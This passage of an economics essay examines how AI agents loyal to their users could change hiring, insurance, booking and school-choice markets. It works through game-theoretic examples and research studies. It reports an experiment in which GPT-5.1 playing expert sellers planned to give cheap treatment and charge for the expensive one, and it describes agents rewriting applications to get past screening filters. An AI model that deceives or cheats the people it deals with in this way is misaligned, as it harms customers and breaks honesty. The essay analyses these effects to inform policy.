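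Senders can also study filters and adapt to them. Loder and colleagues describe an arms race over spam, in which senders used filters to test their messages and sometimes responded to a change in filtering within two hours. Ana's agent could similarly rewrite her application until a commercial screening tool accepts it. If enough agents did this to lower the accuracy of the recruiter's filter from 95% to 80%, the number of suitable applications in the 100 would fall from 28 to about 7.5. If recipients only improve their filters, senders are therefore likely to adapt again. Anderson and de Palma find that their main results still hold when recipients can sort messages before reading them, so a small charge can still help.

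Some recipients stop accepting open applications. The Markup took its advertisement off the job sites after a day and relied on word of mouth. It then received far fewer applications, and it found its engineer. Anderson and de Palma's analysis of do-not-call lists suggests that too many recipients will opt out in this way, because they don't consider what senders lose. Here, qualified engineers who knew nobody at The Markup lost the chance to apply.

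A filter would be harder to fool if it ignored the writing and checked licences and past jobs with whoever could confirm them. But it would put newcomers at a disadvantage, as any hiring based on work history does.

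## Private information and the collapse of insurance and other markets

A job applicant usually wants the employer to know her strengths, but someone who sells a faulty car, or buys health insurance after a worrying test result, may prefer to keep quiet. When one side of a market knows more than the other, sellers of good products or low-risk customers may leave the market. Economists call this adverse selection. Loyal agents can cause adverse selection by telling their users things that nobody knew before.

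### Used cars

George Akerlof described the problem in a 1970 article on used cars. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from 0 to 10,000 pounds, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Ideally, every car would be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of 6,000 pounds, only owners who value their cars below that will sell. Those cars are worth 3,000 pounds on average to their owners and 4,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay 6,000. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average no more than three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

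If the owners knew as little as the buyers, each would expect their car to be worth 5,000 pounds to them. Buyers would expect a car to be worth 7,500 to them, so every car could sell for 6,000. An agent that checks its user's car for faults and keeps the results private could therefore help destroy the market, while an agent that inspects cars for buyers could restore it.

### A case with three people

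Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara want health insurance. On average, the insurer would pay out 2 pounds a week for Ana, 4 for Ben and 6 for Cara. Each would pay 50 pence more than their own expected cost to avoid the uncertainty. If none of them knows their own risk, each expects to cost 4 pounds and would pay 4.50. Competition sets the price at 4, and they all buy.

Each then gets an agent that works out its user's risk from medical records and sleep data, which the insurer can't see. Ana's agent tells her that the insurance is worth only 2.50 pounds to her, so she cancels. The other two cost the insurer 5 pounds on average, so the price rises to 5. Ben would pay at most 4.50, so he leaves too, and only Cara stays, paying 6.

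| | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Cara's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows their risk | −1.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Everybody's agent works it out | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each agent gave correct advice at the price it faced, but the total gain fell by two thirds. Ana is better off, but Ben and Cara lose more than she gains. Before learning their risks, all three would have preferred that nobody find out, since each could then expect to gain 50 pence instead of about 17. But if only one of them had an agent, that person could expect to gain a pound, because they would cancel if their risk turned out to be low. Each therefore has a reason to get an agent, even though the group is worse off when all three have one.

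### Policies that offer less cover

Insurers can also vary how much of a loss they cover. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this in 1976. Suppose Ana and Cara each have 10,000 pounds and might lose 6,400 of it. Ana's chance of losing it is one in four and Cara's is one in two, and each woman's well-being is the square root of her money. Cara can buy full cover for 3,200 pounds, her expected loss. A fair price for Ana's full cover would be 1,600 pounds, but Cara would buy that policy too.

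To keep Cara from buying Ana's policy, an insurer has to limit its cover so much that Cara prefers to pay 3,200 pounds for full cover. With these numbers, Ana's policy costs about 260 pounds and pays only about 1,050 pounds of a 6,400-pound loss. Accepting so little cover is a costly signal of low risk, because it is a bigger sacrifice for somebody who is more likely to claim. In this model, the low-risk customers are the ones made worse off by the hidden information.

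An insurer can't keep both customers on a shared policy, because a rival could attract only Ana by offering slightly less cover at a lower price. Sometimes no set of policies lasts. For example, if only one customer in ten were high-risk, Ana would prefer shared full cover at 1,760 pounds to her limited policy, but a rival could still draw her away from the shared policy.

### When better choices made things worse

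Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied this problem using data from a large firm that had made a major change to its employees' health insurance. Handel examined how much their choices reflected inertia, the tendency to keep the same plan when a different one would suit them better.

To measure inertia, Handel compared two groups of about 1,500 employees each (LSE, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, 2014). One group joined the firm in the year the premium for comprehensive insurance went up, so they had no existing plan. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of them would keep comprehensive insurance if they did nothing. The groups were almost identical demographically, but the newcomers were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance, which suggests that many of the earlier group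 kept it only out of inertia. After allowing for health risks and attitudes to risk, Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

Handel then simulated a policy that nudged people towards better plans. His working paper, *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets* (2011), reports that welfare rose if premiums stayed fixed. When premiums adjusted to reflect who was in each plan, the same policy doubled the loss from adverse selection and reduced consumer welfare. Inertia had been keeping healthier employees in the comprehensive plan, where their premiums helped pay for sicker colleagues.

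The fall in welfare comes from a simulation of one firm, so it doesn't show what would happen elsewhere. But a loyal agent that rechecks its user's insurance every year would do much the same as Handel's nudge, and probably more thoroughly.

### What decides whether better choices help

Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2018), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, set out a model that can go either way. What a person is willing to pay for insurance is

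*w* = *s* + *c* + *f*

where *c* is what the insurer expects to spend on them, *s* is how much more than this the protection is really worth to them, and *f* is the effect of mistakes and missing information. People buy if *w* is at least as high as the price, and competition sets the price equal to the average cost of those who buy. The total gain is the sum of *s* over all the buyers.

An agent that removes *f* changes both how many people want insurance and who buys it. The change in demand does harm if people's mistakes had led them to buy cover they would otherwise wrongly go without. If people differ mostly in *c*, the agent sorts them by cost and drives up the price, but if they differ mostly in *s*, it directs insurance to the people who value the protection most.

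In the earlier case, *s* was 50 pence for everybody and only *c* varied. Suppose instead that Ana, Ben and Cara each cost the insurer 4 pounds, including administration, but the insurance is worth 3 pounds to Ana, who has large savings, 4.50 to Ben and 6 to Cara. If nobody knows what the insurance is worth to them and they all buy it, the total gain is again 1.50. When their agents do the same job as in the earlier case and work out these values, Ana leaves, the price stays at 4 pounds, and the total gain rises to 2.50.

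Handel and his colleagues applied the model to more than 35,000 employees of one large firm, using their insurance claims and a survey of what they knew about their plans. Mistakes and missing information added an average of $1,787 to what employees would pay for the more generous plan. Expected costs were high and varied a lot, but the extra value of protection was low and varied little. In the simulation, removing the mistakes cut the share of people in the generous plan from 85% to 9%, and the market then achieved only 15% of the possible gain.

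In *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky (2021) found the opposite on California's public insurance exchange. They analysed nearly ten million choices from 2014 to 2018, when four insurers dominated the market. Nearly 80% of people who renewed kept the same plan, and inertia was equivalent to a switching cost of $2,324 a year. California also had risk adjustment, in which insurers with healthier customers pay those with sicker ones. The table shows the results of simulations that removed inertia.

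| Market | Change in average premium | Change in yearly welfare per person |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | −13.2% | +$902 |
| No market power | −0.9% | +$547 |
| No risk adjustment | −10.9% | +$658 |
| Neither | −2.9% | +$250 |

Inertia had let insurers charge more without losing many customers. Removing it still made adverse selection worse, but the increased competition more than made up for the harm, which is another case of the second best. But removing inertia raised welfare even without market power or risk adjustment, so these can't fully explain why the result differs from Handel's.

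About 3% of people gave up insurance when inertia disappeared. Saltzman and colleagues assume that people's choices reflect what insurance is worth to them, but acknowledge that the losses from people leaving would be larger if people misjudge its value. A loyal agent would also need to correct that misjudgment. Handel and colleagues cite work by Polyakova as another case where better choices improved welfare, so agents will not necessarily ruin every insurance market.

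### Agents in markets for expert services

Sometimes the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. A mechanic can replace a part that was working, and the car's owner may never find out. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such markets with GPT-5.1 playing both experts and customers.

In each market, four experts competed for four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the experts knew which. Solving it was worth 10 to the customer. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved either kind. Experts posted a price for each treatment, and customers could stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

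Erlei and Meub ran 50 one-off markets for each of 12 combinations of rules and instructions. With no special rules, experts could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. When customers could verify which treatment they had received, experts had to charge the matching price. Under liability, experts had to solve the customer's problem but could still overcharge. The table shows how many customers took part.

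| Experts' instructions | No rules | Verifiable treatment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | None | All | All |
| Maximise own payoff | None | None | All |
| Care only about fairness | None | None | All |
| Maximise joint payoff | Almost all | All | All |

An expert told to maximise its own payoff resembles a loyal agent for a business. With no rules, these experts charged about 5 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. Honest treatment at those prices would have left customers with 4 on average and experts with 2. But the experts planned to give everybody the cheap treatment and charge 7, at an average loss of 2 to customers. Customers rightly stayed away, so both sides missed the gains from honest treatment.

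Liability solved this problem. Experts charged up to 8 and kept overcharging, but this only moved money from customers to experts. Verification was less reliable. Under it, experts with no stated goal attracted every customer, even though they earned more from the cheap treatment and planned to give it to everybody. At their prices, this would have left customers with an average payoff of 1, less than they could get by staying out of the market.

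When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part. Customers looked at prices and largely ignored what experts stood to gain by cheating, so the cheating continued. When there were no rules and customers could not recognise experts from earlier rounds, experts with no stated goal undertreated almost 100% of big problems, compared with 73% in an earlier experiment with people. Agents and people earned almost the same total, but Erlei and Meub rate the agents' market as far more efficient, at 47% of the possible gain against 13%. The ratings differ mainly because the human experts could also earn 1.6 by staying out, which raised the baseline.

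Letting customers recognise individual experts raised total income when experts had no stated goal but lowered it when experts maximised their own payoff. The study used only one model, and a buyer's agent that understood the experts' incentives could do better. But a competent buyer's agent might stay out of a market that has no liability rule.

### When agents can prove what they know

If agents can prove what they know, private information may come out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model of this in 1981. Suppose the insurer charges 4 pounds to anyone who reveals nothing. Ana's agent proves that she costs only 2, and she pays 2. The remaining customers cost 5 on average, so the insurer would charge them 5, and Ben's agent proves that he costs only 4. The insurer can then infer that anyone who still reveals nothing costs 6, and it charges Cara 6. All three have insurance,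 each gains 50 pence, and the total gain is back to 1.50 pounds.

Economists use the word "unravelling" for both this process and the collapse of trade. Disclosure can prevent a collapse because low-risk people reveal their risk and stay in the market, instead of leaving as they do in a collapse.

The proof has to cost less than the 50 pence that insurance adds for Ana and for Ben. If it costs 30 pence, they both still provide it, and the total gain is 90 pence. If it costs 60 pence, they both leave and the market collapses as before. Agents could prevent this collapse by retrieving and verifying records at almost no cost.

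The insurer also needs to know why somebody is silent. Suppose Ben's records are on paper, so his agent can't prove his risk. The insurer sees two silent customers and charges both 5 pounds, so Ben drops out. Someone with no agent could be in the same position. Disclosure works best when everybody can prove their risk, which is another reason the premise about representation matters.

### Privacy and its price

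Cara has little privacy even if she never shared a medical record, because the insurer can infer her risk once the others have shared theirs. Asking each person for consent doesn't prevent this, since Ana and Ben consent willingly. Someone who stays silent for an unrelated reason, such as not wanting a former partner to find their address, will also look like a bad risk.

Cara also pays 6 pounds instead of 4. If she is ill, she may well have less money than the others, so an impartial standard could favour the shared price even though both outcomes are efficient. Before any of them knew their risk, a shared price would also have protected each of them against turning out to have a high risk like Cara's. An insurer could provide this protection with a long-term contract signed before people's agents look at the data, but the contract would have to stop Ana from leaving when she learns that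 her risk is low.

A law could forbid insurers from using health data to set prices. On its own, this would help Cara only until Ana's agent told Ana to cancel. The law could also forbid agents from estimating their users' risks, but this would be hard to enforce because agents can infer so much from ordinary records. It could harm Cara, too, by stopping her agent from finding a warning sign and sending her to a doctor in time.

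### Compulsory cover and risk adjustment

Compulsory insurance stops people from leaving. If Ana, Ben and Cara must all buy at 4 pounds, the total gain is 1.50 pounds whatever information their agents have. Ana pays 1.50 pounds more than the insurance is worth to her, in effect a tax to help the others.

Governments usually enforce such a rule with a penalty. A penalty of more than 1.50 pounds would keep all three insured. A penalty of 1 pound would not keep Ana insured, but it would keep Ben, who would rather pay 5 pounds for insurance worth 4.50 pounds to him than pay the penalty. The total gain would then be 1 pound.

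As Saltzman and colleagues recount, the American penalty for going without insurance started in 2014 at $95 or 1% of income, whichever was larger. By 2016 it had reached $695 or 2.5%. Enrolment on California's exchange rose from 62% of eligible people in 2014 to 70% in 2018, but many still chose to go without insurance. Congress later set the penalty to zero from 2019.

Risk adjustment uses health data to set payments between insurers, so sicker people are not charged more. In the simulation by Handel and colleagues, fully effective risk adjustment raised the share of people in the generous plan only from 84.6% to 88.5% when people were choosing badly, but from 9.1% to 63.5% when they made no mistakes. Eliminating mistakes and adding risk adjustment together still left total welfare slightly below its original level, though fewer people lost large sums by picking the wrong plan. A government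 that expects loyal agents to spread through health insurance therefore has good reason to improve risk adjustment first.

Forcing people to sell their used cars would make little sense. But disclosing the condition of a gearbox doesn't invade anyone's privacy, so agents that share inspection reports could give car buyers much of the benefit that compulsory cover gives Cara.

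## Places allocated without prices: bookings and school choice

An insurer can change its prices in response to what agents reveal. Restaurants, driving-test centres and state schools usually don't use prices to decide who gets a place, so they need another rule. That rule determines what a loyal agent can do for its user, and how much of the user's gain is a loss to someone else.

### The race to book

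The simplest rule is first come, first served. Suppose a test centre releases 100 driving tests at nine o'clock and 300 learners want one. When people book by hand, the tests go to whoever is free at nine and types quickly. This is fairly arbitrary, but someone who sets an alarm and waits probably wants a test more than someone who doesn't bother. Once every learner has an agent, waiting takes no effort and no longer shows how much they want a test, so the tests go to the learners with the fastest software.

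If all 300 learners then pay 10 pounds for a faster agent, they spend 3,000 pounds in total without adding to the centre's 100 tests, as in other contests for a fixed prize. If each agent also checks for cancellations every five seconds, the website receives 216,000 requests an hour.

Agents can also book places that their users may not want. If three restaurants have 20 tables each and 60 couples want to eat out, there is a table for every couple. But if every agent tries to book all three restaurants so that its users can decide on the day, the fastest 20 agents take all 60 tables. Their users gain only a little extra choice, and the agents cancel 40 of the tables that afternoon. If other couples take only half of those tables at such short notice, 20 tables stay empty and 20 couples eat at home. If the agents don't bother to cancel, 40 couples eat at home.

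Resellers use software to book places they don't want and sell them at a profit. This has happened with driving tests in Britain and visa appointments in several countries. Resale may move a test from someone who hardly needs it to someone who can't get to work without driving. But it favours people with money, the reseller adds no tests, and places that don't sell may go unused.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on resale. The American BOTS Act of 2016 targets software that gets around limits on buying event tickets, and a New York law of 2024 stops websites from selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's consent. Neither law would stop Ana's own agent from booking her dinner a millisecond after the tables appear. Putting the diner's name on each booking would make resale harder but wouldn't slow her agent either.

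### Batches, lotteries and deposits

A website can end the race by treating all requests that arrive within a set period as simultaneous. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed this for financial exchanges in 2015. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, so a trader who reacts to news a fraction of a second sooner can profit from other traders' out-of-date prices. Firms spend heavily to gain that fraction. If the exchange held an auction at short, regular intervals, a tiny lead would rarely matter and traders would have to compete on price.

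A test centre could also collect requests until noon. But it has no prices to compare, so it would need to choose by lottery or give some people priority. In a lottery, Ben has the same chance as everyone else even if he needs the test for a job. Entering also takes an agent almost no effort. If agents enter another 700 people who are only mildly interested, Ben's chance falls from one in three to one in ten.

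A deposit would discourage casual entries and spare bookings but, as with job applications, it would exclude people who can't spare the money.

The centre could instead use the lottery to decide the order in which people choose. Each person ranks the available times. A computer then goes through the people in random order and gives each one the remaining time they ranked highest. Economists call this random serial dictatorship. Ben can't affect when his turn comes, and when it does he gets the remaining time he ranked highest, so he can't gain by misreporting what he wants. An allocation rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

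| Rule | What a loyal agent does | Who may do badly |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Checks constantly and books first | People with a slow agent or none |
| Simple lottery | Enters every draw | People who badly need a place |
| Deposit | Holds only places worth the deposit | People who are short of cash |
| Lottery for the order of choice | Lists its user's real preferences | People who get a late turn |

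### Two ways to assign school places

School places are more complicated to allocate because some children have priority at some schools, for example if they live nearby or have a sibling there. Many cities ask families to rank schools and then assign places by a fixed procedure.

Under the Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, every child first applies to the school at the top of their list. Each school admits applicants in order of priority until it is full, and these places are final. Rejected children then apply to their second choices, which may already be full, and so on. Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, differs only in that places are provisional, so a full school will replace a child it has accepted if one with higher priority applies later.

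Ana, Ben and Cara each have one child, and schools A, B and C have one place each. Ana and Ben both prefer A, then B, then C. Cara prefers B, then A, then C. School A gives priority to Ana's child, then Ben's, then Cara's. School B gives priority to Ben's child, then Ana's, then Cara's. If all three parents list the schools honestly, the two procedures run as follows, with each parent's name standing for their child.

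| Round | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben apply to A, and Cara applies to B. A admits Ana and B admits Cara. | Ana and Ben apply to A, and Cara applies to B. A holds Ana and rejects Ben. B holds Cara. |
| 2 | Ben applies to B, which is full. | Ben applies to B, which holds him and rejects Cara. |
| 3 | Ben applies to C and gets in. | Cara applies to A, which keeps Ana. |
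| 4 | – | Cara applies to C and gets in. |

The Boston mechanism sends Ben's child to Ben's last choice, even though the child had priority over Cara's at B. A loyal agent can prevent this by putting B at the top of Ben's list. B then admits his child in the first round, and Cara's child goes to C because A is also full. The agent has moved the loss from Ben to Cara. Under deferred acceptance, Ben could have had the same result with an honest list.

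The agent lowers the total benefit to the families, but that may not make the outcome worse. Suppose a first choice is worth 10 to a family, a second choice 6 and a third choice nothing. Under the Boston mechanism, honest lists produce a total of 20. The agent's change reduces this to 16, because Ben gains 6 and Cara loses 10. An impartial observer who considered only these numbers would want Ben's agent to leave his list alone. But the numbers don't reflect B's reason for giving Ben's child priority. A place at B may deserve more weight than Ben's ranking suggests if an older sister already goes there, but it deserves no extra weight if the priority came from a coin toss.

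Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for families because being rejected by one school doesn't hurt a child's chances at the others. Ben can try for A first, and B will then consider his child exactly as if he had put B at the top. His agent therefore can't help him by predicting what other families will do. It can still help him find out which school he prefers, which can harm Cara only by leading him to compete for a place she also wants.

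This protection disappears if the city tightly limits how many schools a family can list. With only three lines on the form, Ben would have to decide whether to use one for a school he probably can't get into, and a well-informed agent would be valuable again.

### Honest families and Boston's reform

People understood how to rank schools strategically under the Boston mechanism long before AI agents existed. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) quotes advice to parents to find a school they like that has too few applicants and rank it first. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) describes a Boston parents' group that met to discuss such tactics. In its guide for 2004, the city told families who wanted a better chance at their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools".

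In 2008, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez analysed what happens when some families list schools honestly and others choose whatever list serves them best. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2018) summarises their result, which assumes every school ranks all the children without ties. In effect, an honest family loses its priority at any school it doesn't list first. Ben's honest list, for example, puts his child behind Cara's at B. In the equilibrium that families like best, strategic families do at least as well under the Boston mechanism as they would under deferred acceptance, while honest families may do better or worse.

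Boston changed its system soon after economists criticised it. In 2003, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez published an analysis of the mechanism, and the Boston Globe reported on it. City officials invited them to a meeting that October and later set up a task force. The task force recommended top trading cycles, another strategy-proof system, in which children can in effect exchange their priorities at different schools, but the city adopted deferred acceptance in 2005.

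The city's officials explained that the old system forced families to strategise without knowing what other families would choose or how many rivals they had, which made assignment a "high-stakes gamble". They also wanted to reduce the harm to parents who strategised badly or not at all. The city also wanted reliable information about which schools were popular, which it couldn't get from lists that families had written strategically. England banned similar systems in 2007, believing that they gave sophisticated families an unfair advantage (Mennle and Seuken, 2014, *Trade-offs in School Choice*).

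If every family had an equally good AI agent, that advantage could disappear without any reform. The invisible-hand argument would then seem to apply, since the harm to honest families came from unequal advice. The outcome depends on how the schools rank children and how well the agents can predict one another.

### If every family has a good agent

Haluk Ergin and Sönmez studied the Boston mechanism when all families are strategic and know one another's preferences, and schools rank children without ties. They found that no equilibrium is better for any child than deferred acceptance with honest lists, and some are worse. Even if every family in a city had an excellent agent, the Boston mechanism would at best produce the result that deferred acceptance gives families without agents.

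They could do worse if, for example, Ana prefers school A to B and Ben prefers B to A, but A gives priority to Ben's child and B to Ana's. Two cautious agents might each list the safe school first. Ana's child then goes to B and Ben's to A, though both parents would like to swap. Neither agent can improve the result by changing only its own list. If Ana's agent listed A first, Ben's child would still take the place there and hers would go to B. Honest lists would have given both families their first choice. Agents that could talk to each other might fix this, because neither family has anything to lose by coordinating.

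Coordination is harder when many families want the same few places. Suppose two schools, Oak and Elm, have 50 places each, and last year 90 families put Oak first and 30 put Elm first. A loyal agent that sees these figures will tell a family that likes both schools about equally to put Elm first. If 60 of the 90 Oak families follow this advice from the same model, Elm has 90 first choices and Oak has 30, so the agents have only moved the crowding from Oak to Elm. A company could avoid this by sending some of its users to each school, but it would then be deciding which of its customers give up the better school.

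The case against the Boston mechanism is weaker when schools use a lottery instead of ranking children in advance. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all prefer school A to B and B to C, but by different amounts.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cara | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under deferred acceptance they all submit the same honest list. Each child has an equal chance of each school, so each family expects a third of the total value, or about 0.33. Under the Boston mechanism, Cara's agent puts B first. No other family does, so her child is sure to get in and she gets 0.4. Ana and Ben now each have a half chance of A, instead of a third, and a half chance of C, so they also expect 0.4 each. Everyone is better off, and no family can gain by changing its list.

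Deferred acceptance uses only the order of each family's preferences, so it makes no difference that Cara minds missing A less than the others do. Under the Boston mechanism, a family has to give up its best chance at A to be sure of B, and only a family that likes B nearly as much will do it. The risk works a little like a price, which this kind of allocation otherwise lacks. Abdulkadiroğlu, Yeon-Koo Che and Yosuke Yasuda developed this argument in 2011. They also showed that honest families can benefit, as Ana and Ben do here, because strategic families stop competing for the most popular school.

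Their result depends on families ranking the schools in the same order and on every child having the same priority. Babaioff and colleagues relax the first assumption and find that, in large random markets with lotteries, many honest and many strategic families prefer the Boston mechanism, while many of both prefer deferred acceptance.

They also find that honesty can be an advantage. In one of their examples, three strategic families compete for two schools with one place each, and all three value the first school at 3 and the second at 2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each family ranks the first school top with 80% probability and expects to gain about 1.67. If one family is known to be honest, the other two rank the first school top only 60% of the time. The honest family then expects 1.80 and the others 1.60 each. Both places are always filled, so the total is 5 in both cases and the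 honest family's gain comes entirely from the other two.

This gives a company a reason to announce that its agents always list honestly, if other companies' agents believe the announcement and respond to it. In the earlier terms, such an agent would be loyal as a policy, although a particular family might have done better with a strategic list. If every company made the same announcement, no agents would be left to respond by stepping aside.

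### What strategy-proof rules cost

Mennle and Seuken compare the two procedures on the assumption that all families list their true preferences. They find that the Boston mechanism, although it punishes honest lists, gives children better places whenever the comparison has a clear winner. With preference data from Mexico City's high schools, it gave more children their first choice, more children one of their top two, and so on up to their top five. They also examine a version, used in the German city of Freiburg, in which children skip schools that are already full. This version falls between the other two both in how well it encourages honest lists and in how good the resulting places are, so a city can give up some of one to get more of the other.

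The advantage may shrink in large cities. Ortega (2026), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, proves that when preferences are random and families list them honestly, the ratio between the two procedures' average results approaches one as the number of children grows, though slowly. In simulations with 10,000 children and 10,000 single-place schools, the average child got their 8.4th choice under the Boston mechanism and their 9.7th under deferred acceptance. Real families' preferences are far more alike than random ones, so these figures can't be applied directly to any city.

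Field studies disagree about which procedure leaves families better off. According to Babaioff and colleagues, research on Cambridge, Massachusetts, and on Barcelona found that both honest and strategic families gain from the Boston mechanism, with strategic families gaining more. Research on Amsterdam found that families would do better under deferred acceptance. A study of a neighbourhood in Beijing found that honest families gained relative to strategic ones. Another study argues that families can lose from the Boston mechanism because they misjudge how many others want each school. Agents that forecast demand well might correct that mistake, which would strengthen the case for keeping the mechanism once agents are common.

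Strategy-proof rules can also leave people worse off when each person needs more than one thing. Budish and Estelle Cantillon showed this in 2012 with data on how Harvard Business School assigned courses. Students submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each student one course per round, reversing the order of students every round. Students could gain by ranking popular courses higher than they wanted them, and this did harm. Yet the system served students better on average than the strategy-proof alternative, in which students take turns in random order and each chooses all their courses at once.

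A small example shows why. Four courses have one place each, and Ana and Ben take two courses each.

| | Finance | Marketing | Strategy | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's value | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben's value | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

If Ana chooses both her courses first, her agent takes finance and marketing. She gets 13 and Ben gets 2. If Ben goes first, the figures are reversed, so the total is 15 either way. If they take turns and Ana starts, she takes finance, Ben takes marketing and strategy, and she gets accounting, for a total of 22. When Ana chooses both first, her agent takes a marketing place worth 3 to her and 10 to Ben. It reports her preferences honestly and still wastes most of that place's value.

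Deferred acceptance can be inefficient even with one place per student. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of New York City students could have gone to a school they preferred without making any other student worse off. Deferred acceptance ruled out these improvements because they would have violated schools' priorities. An efficiency-adjusted version recovers such gains by setting aside some priorities that don't help the students who hold them, but it is not fully strategy-proof.

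### Language models as applicants

People often misstate their preferences even when honesty is the best strategy. In one experiment that Hoshino and colleagues describe, only 45% to 55% of participants listed their true preferences under deferred acceptance. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, where a false list sometimes gets a participant a better place, 65% to 70% listed their true preferences. So an agent could help its user under deferred acceptance by submitting the user's true preferences.

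*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether language models rank schools correctly under deferred acceptance. Four models played students in a market with four students and four schools. The researchers chose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B partly because these models still made mistakes. The models put between 1% (GPT-4o) and nearly 8% (Gemini) of school pairs in the wrong order.

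Briefly explaining to the models that a rejection only sends the student on to the next school cut the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts that told them to trace the procedure round by round, or to think about what other students would do, made play worse overall. A company that instructs its agent to outwit the other applicants could therefore harm its own users. It could also harm other applicants, because a child who takes the wrong place may displace another child.

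Hoshino and colleagues used newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in markets with five applicants and five places. Their agents knew everyone's preferences. Some submitted lists under one of five procedures, including the Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance. Others had no central procedure and negotiated their own matches in up to 30 rounds of conversation.

The researchers checked how often the result was stable, meaning that no applicant and school both preferred each other to their current matches. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the experimenters paired the negotiating agents at random in each round, the agents reached a stable result in at most 60% of trials in any setting. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, and in a few settings they nearly always reached a stable result, but most of their rates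 were well below those of deferred acceptance. Free conversation between capable agents was a poor substitute for a good procedure here, although these agents couldn't offer each other money as Krier's would.

The agents also listed their preferences honestly far more often than people had under deferred acceptance and the efficiency-adjusted version. That doesn't necessarily mean they understood the incentives. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof and the efficiency-adjusted procedure isn't, yet the agents didn't always list more honestly under top trading cycles. An agent that lists honestly out of habit would serve Ben perfectly under deferred acceptance but send his child to his last choice under the Boston mechanism. To tell habit from understanding, researchers would need to give the same model both procedures with the same preferences and see whether it changes its list when doing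 so would get a better school.

### How much strategic play costs

Strategic behaviour doesn't always do much damage. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so every bidder has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. If Ana values an item at 100 pounds and bids 60, and Ben values it at 80 and bids 65, Ben wins and 20 pounds of value is lost. If both had bid the same fraction of their values, Ana would have won, and the low bids would only have shifted money from the seller to her.

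Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, studied such auctions in a market where AI models bid for the right to answer users' questions. A general theorem guarantees that strategic bidders achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Trivedi and colleagues prove a better guarantee for markets in which at least two bidders always value the item at some fraction α of the average top value or more. The guaranteed share is then

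(1 − 1/*e*) + α/*e*

When α is one half, this is about 82%. Close rivals limit the damage because a bidder who cuts their bid too far loses, and because the item is worth nearly as much to whoever wins instead.

Actual losses were much smaller than the guarantees allow. Trivedi and colleagues simulated 110 models bidding on more than 30,000 questions, and the strategic bidders achieved 99.2% of the best total. In the worst equilibria the researchers found, they achieved 98.8%. The researchers also picked four small groups of models to compare. The largest loss was 5.1%, in a group with one strong general model and three weak specialists. Replacing one specialist with a second strong model reduced the loss to 0.8%.

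These bidders were simulated sellers of AI services in a market with prices, and the totals exclude any effect on outsiders, so the percentages are weak evidence about schools. But the same reasoning applies to schools. When Ben's agent puts B first, Ben gains 6 and Cara's child goes to C instead of B. If Cara thinks C is nearly as good, the move raises the total. It does serious harm only when her child loses a place that no other school can match.

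## Whether a loyal agent should hold back

When Ben's agent put school B at the top of his list, Ben gained 6 and Cara lost 10. A loyal agent ignores Cara's loss unless Ben cares about it. If the company that makes the agent can foresee that moves like this usually do more harm than good, it could build an agent that refuses to make them. Ben would be worse off, and the agent would no longer be fully loyal. Defenders of the invisible-hand argument may still have to accept such an agent, since they justify loyalty by its results.

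### Heath's market failures approach

Business managers face a similar problem. *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (Heath, 2007) describes competition as a prisoner's dilemma that society deliberately imposes on competitors. If two runners both train for an extra hour a day, the more talented one still wins and both have lost an hour. Two shops that undercut each other both lose profit. Society encourages this competition because spectators see a better race and customers pay less. Heath calls competition healthy when it benefits outsiders more than it harms the competitors.

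Competition can easily become unhealthy. In 1994, Hungarian paprika makers mixed ground-up old paint, much of it lead-based, into the spice to improve its colour. Rivals had to do the same to keep up, and many people got lead poisoning.

Heath's main rule is that firms must not profit by exploiting market failures, such as costs they can shift to outsiders, information their customers lack, or market power. They should also obey laws even when nobody enforces them, avoid loopholes that defeat a law's purpose, and not copy rivals who cheat. They shouldn't oppose new rules that would correct a market failure. Managers may still make profit their only aim, as long as their methods are consistent with the purpose of the market.

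These rules go beyond the law, which Heath calls a blunt instrument. The label "now fat free" on a food that never contained fat is true, but it works by misleading people. Russell's robot Robbie would look for such gaps in the law, and Heath's rules would forbid Robbie to use them.

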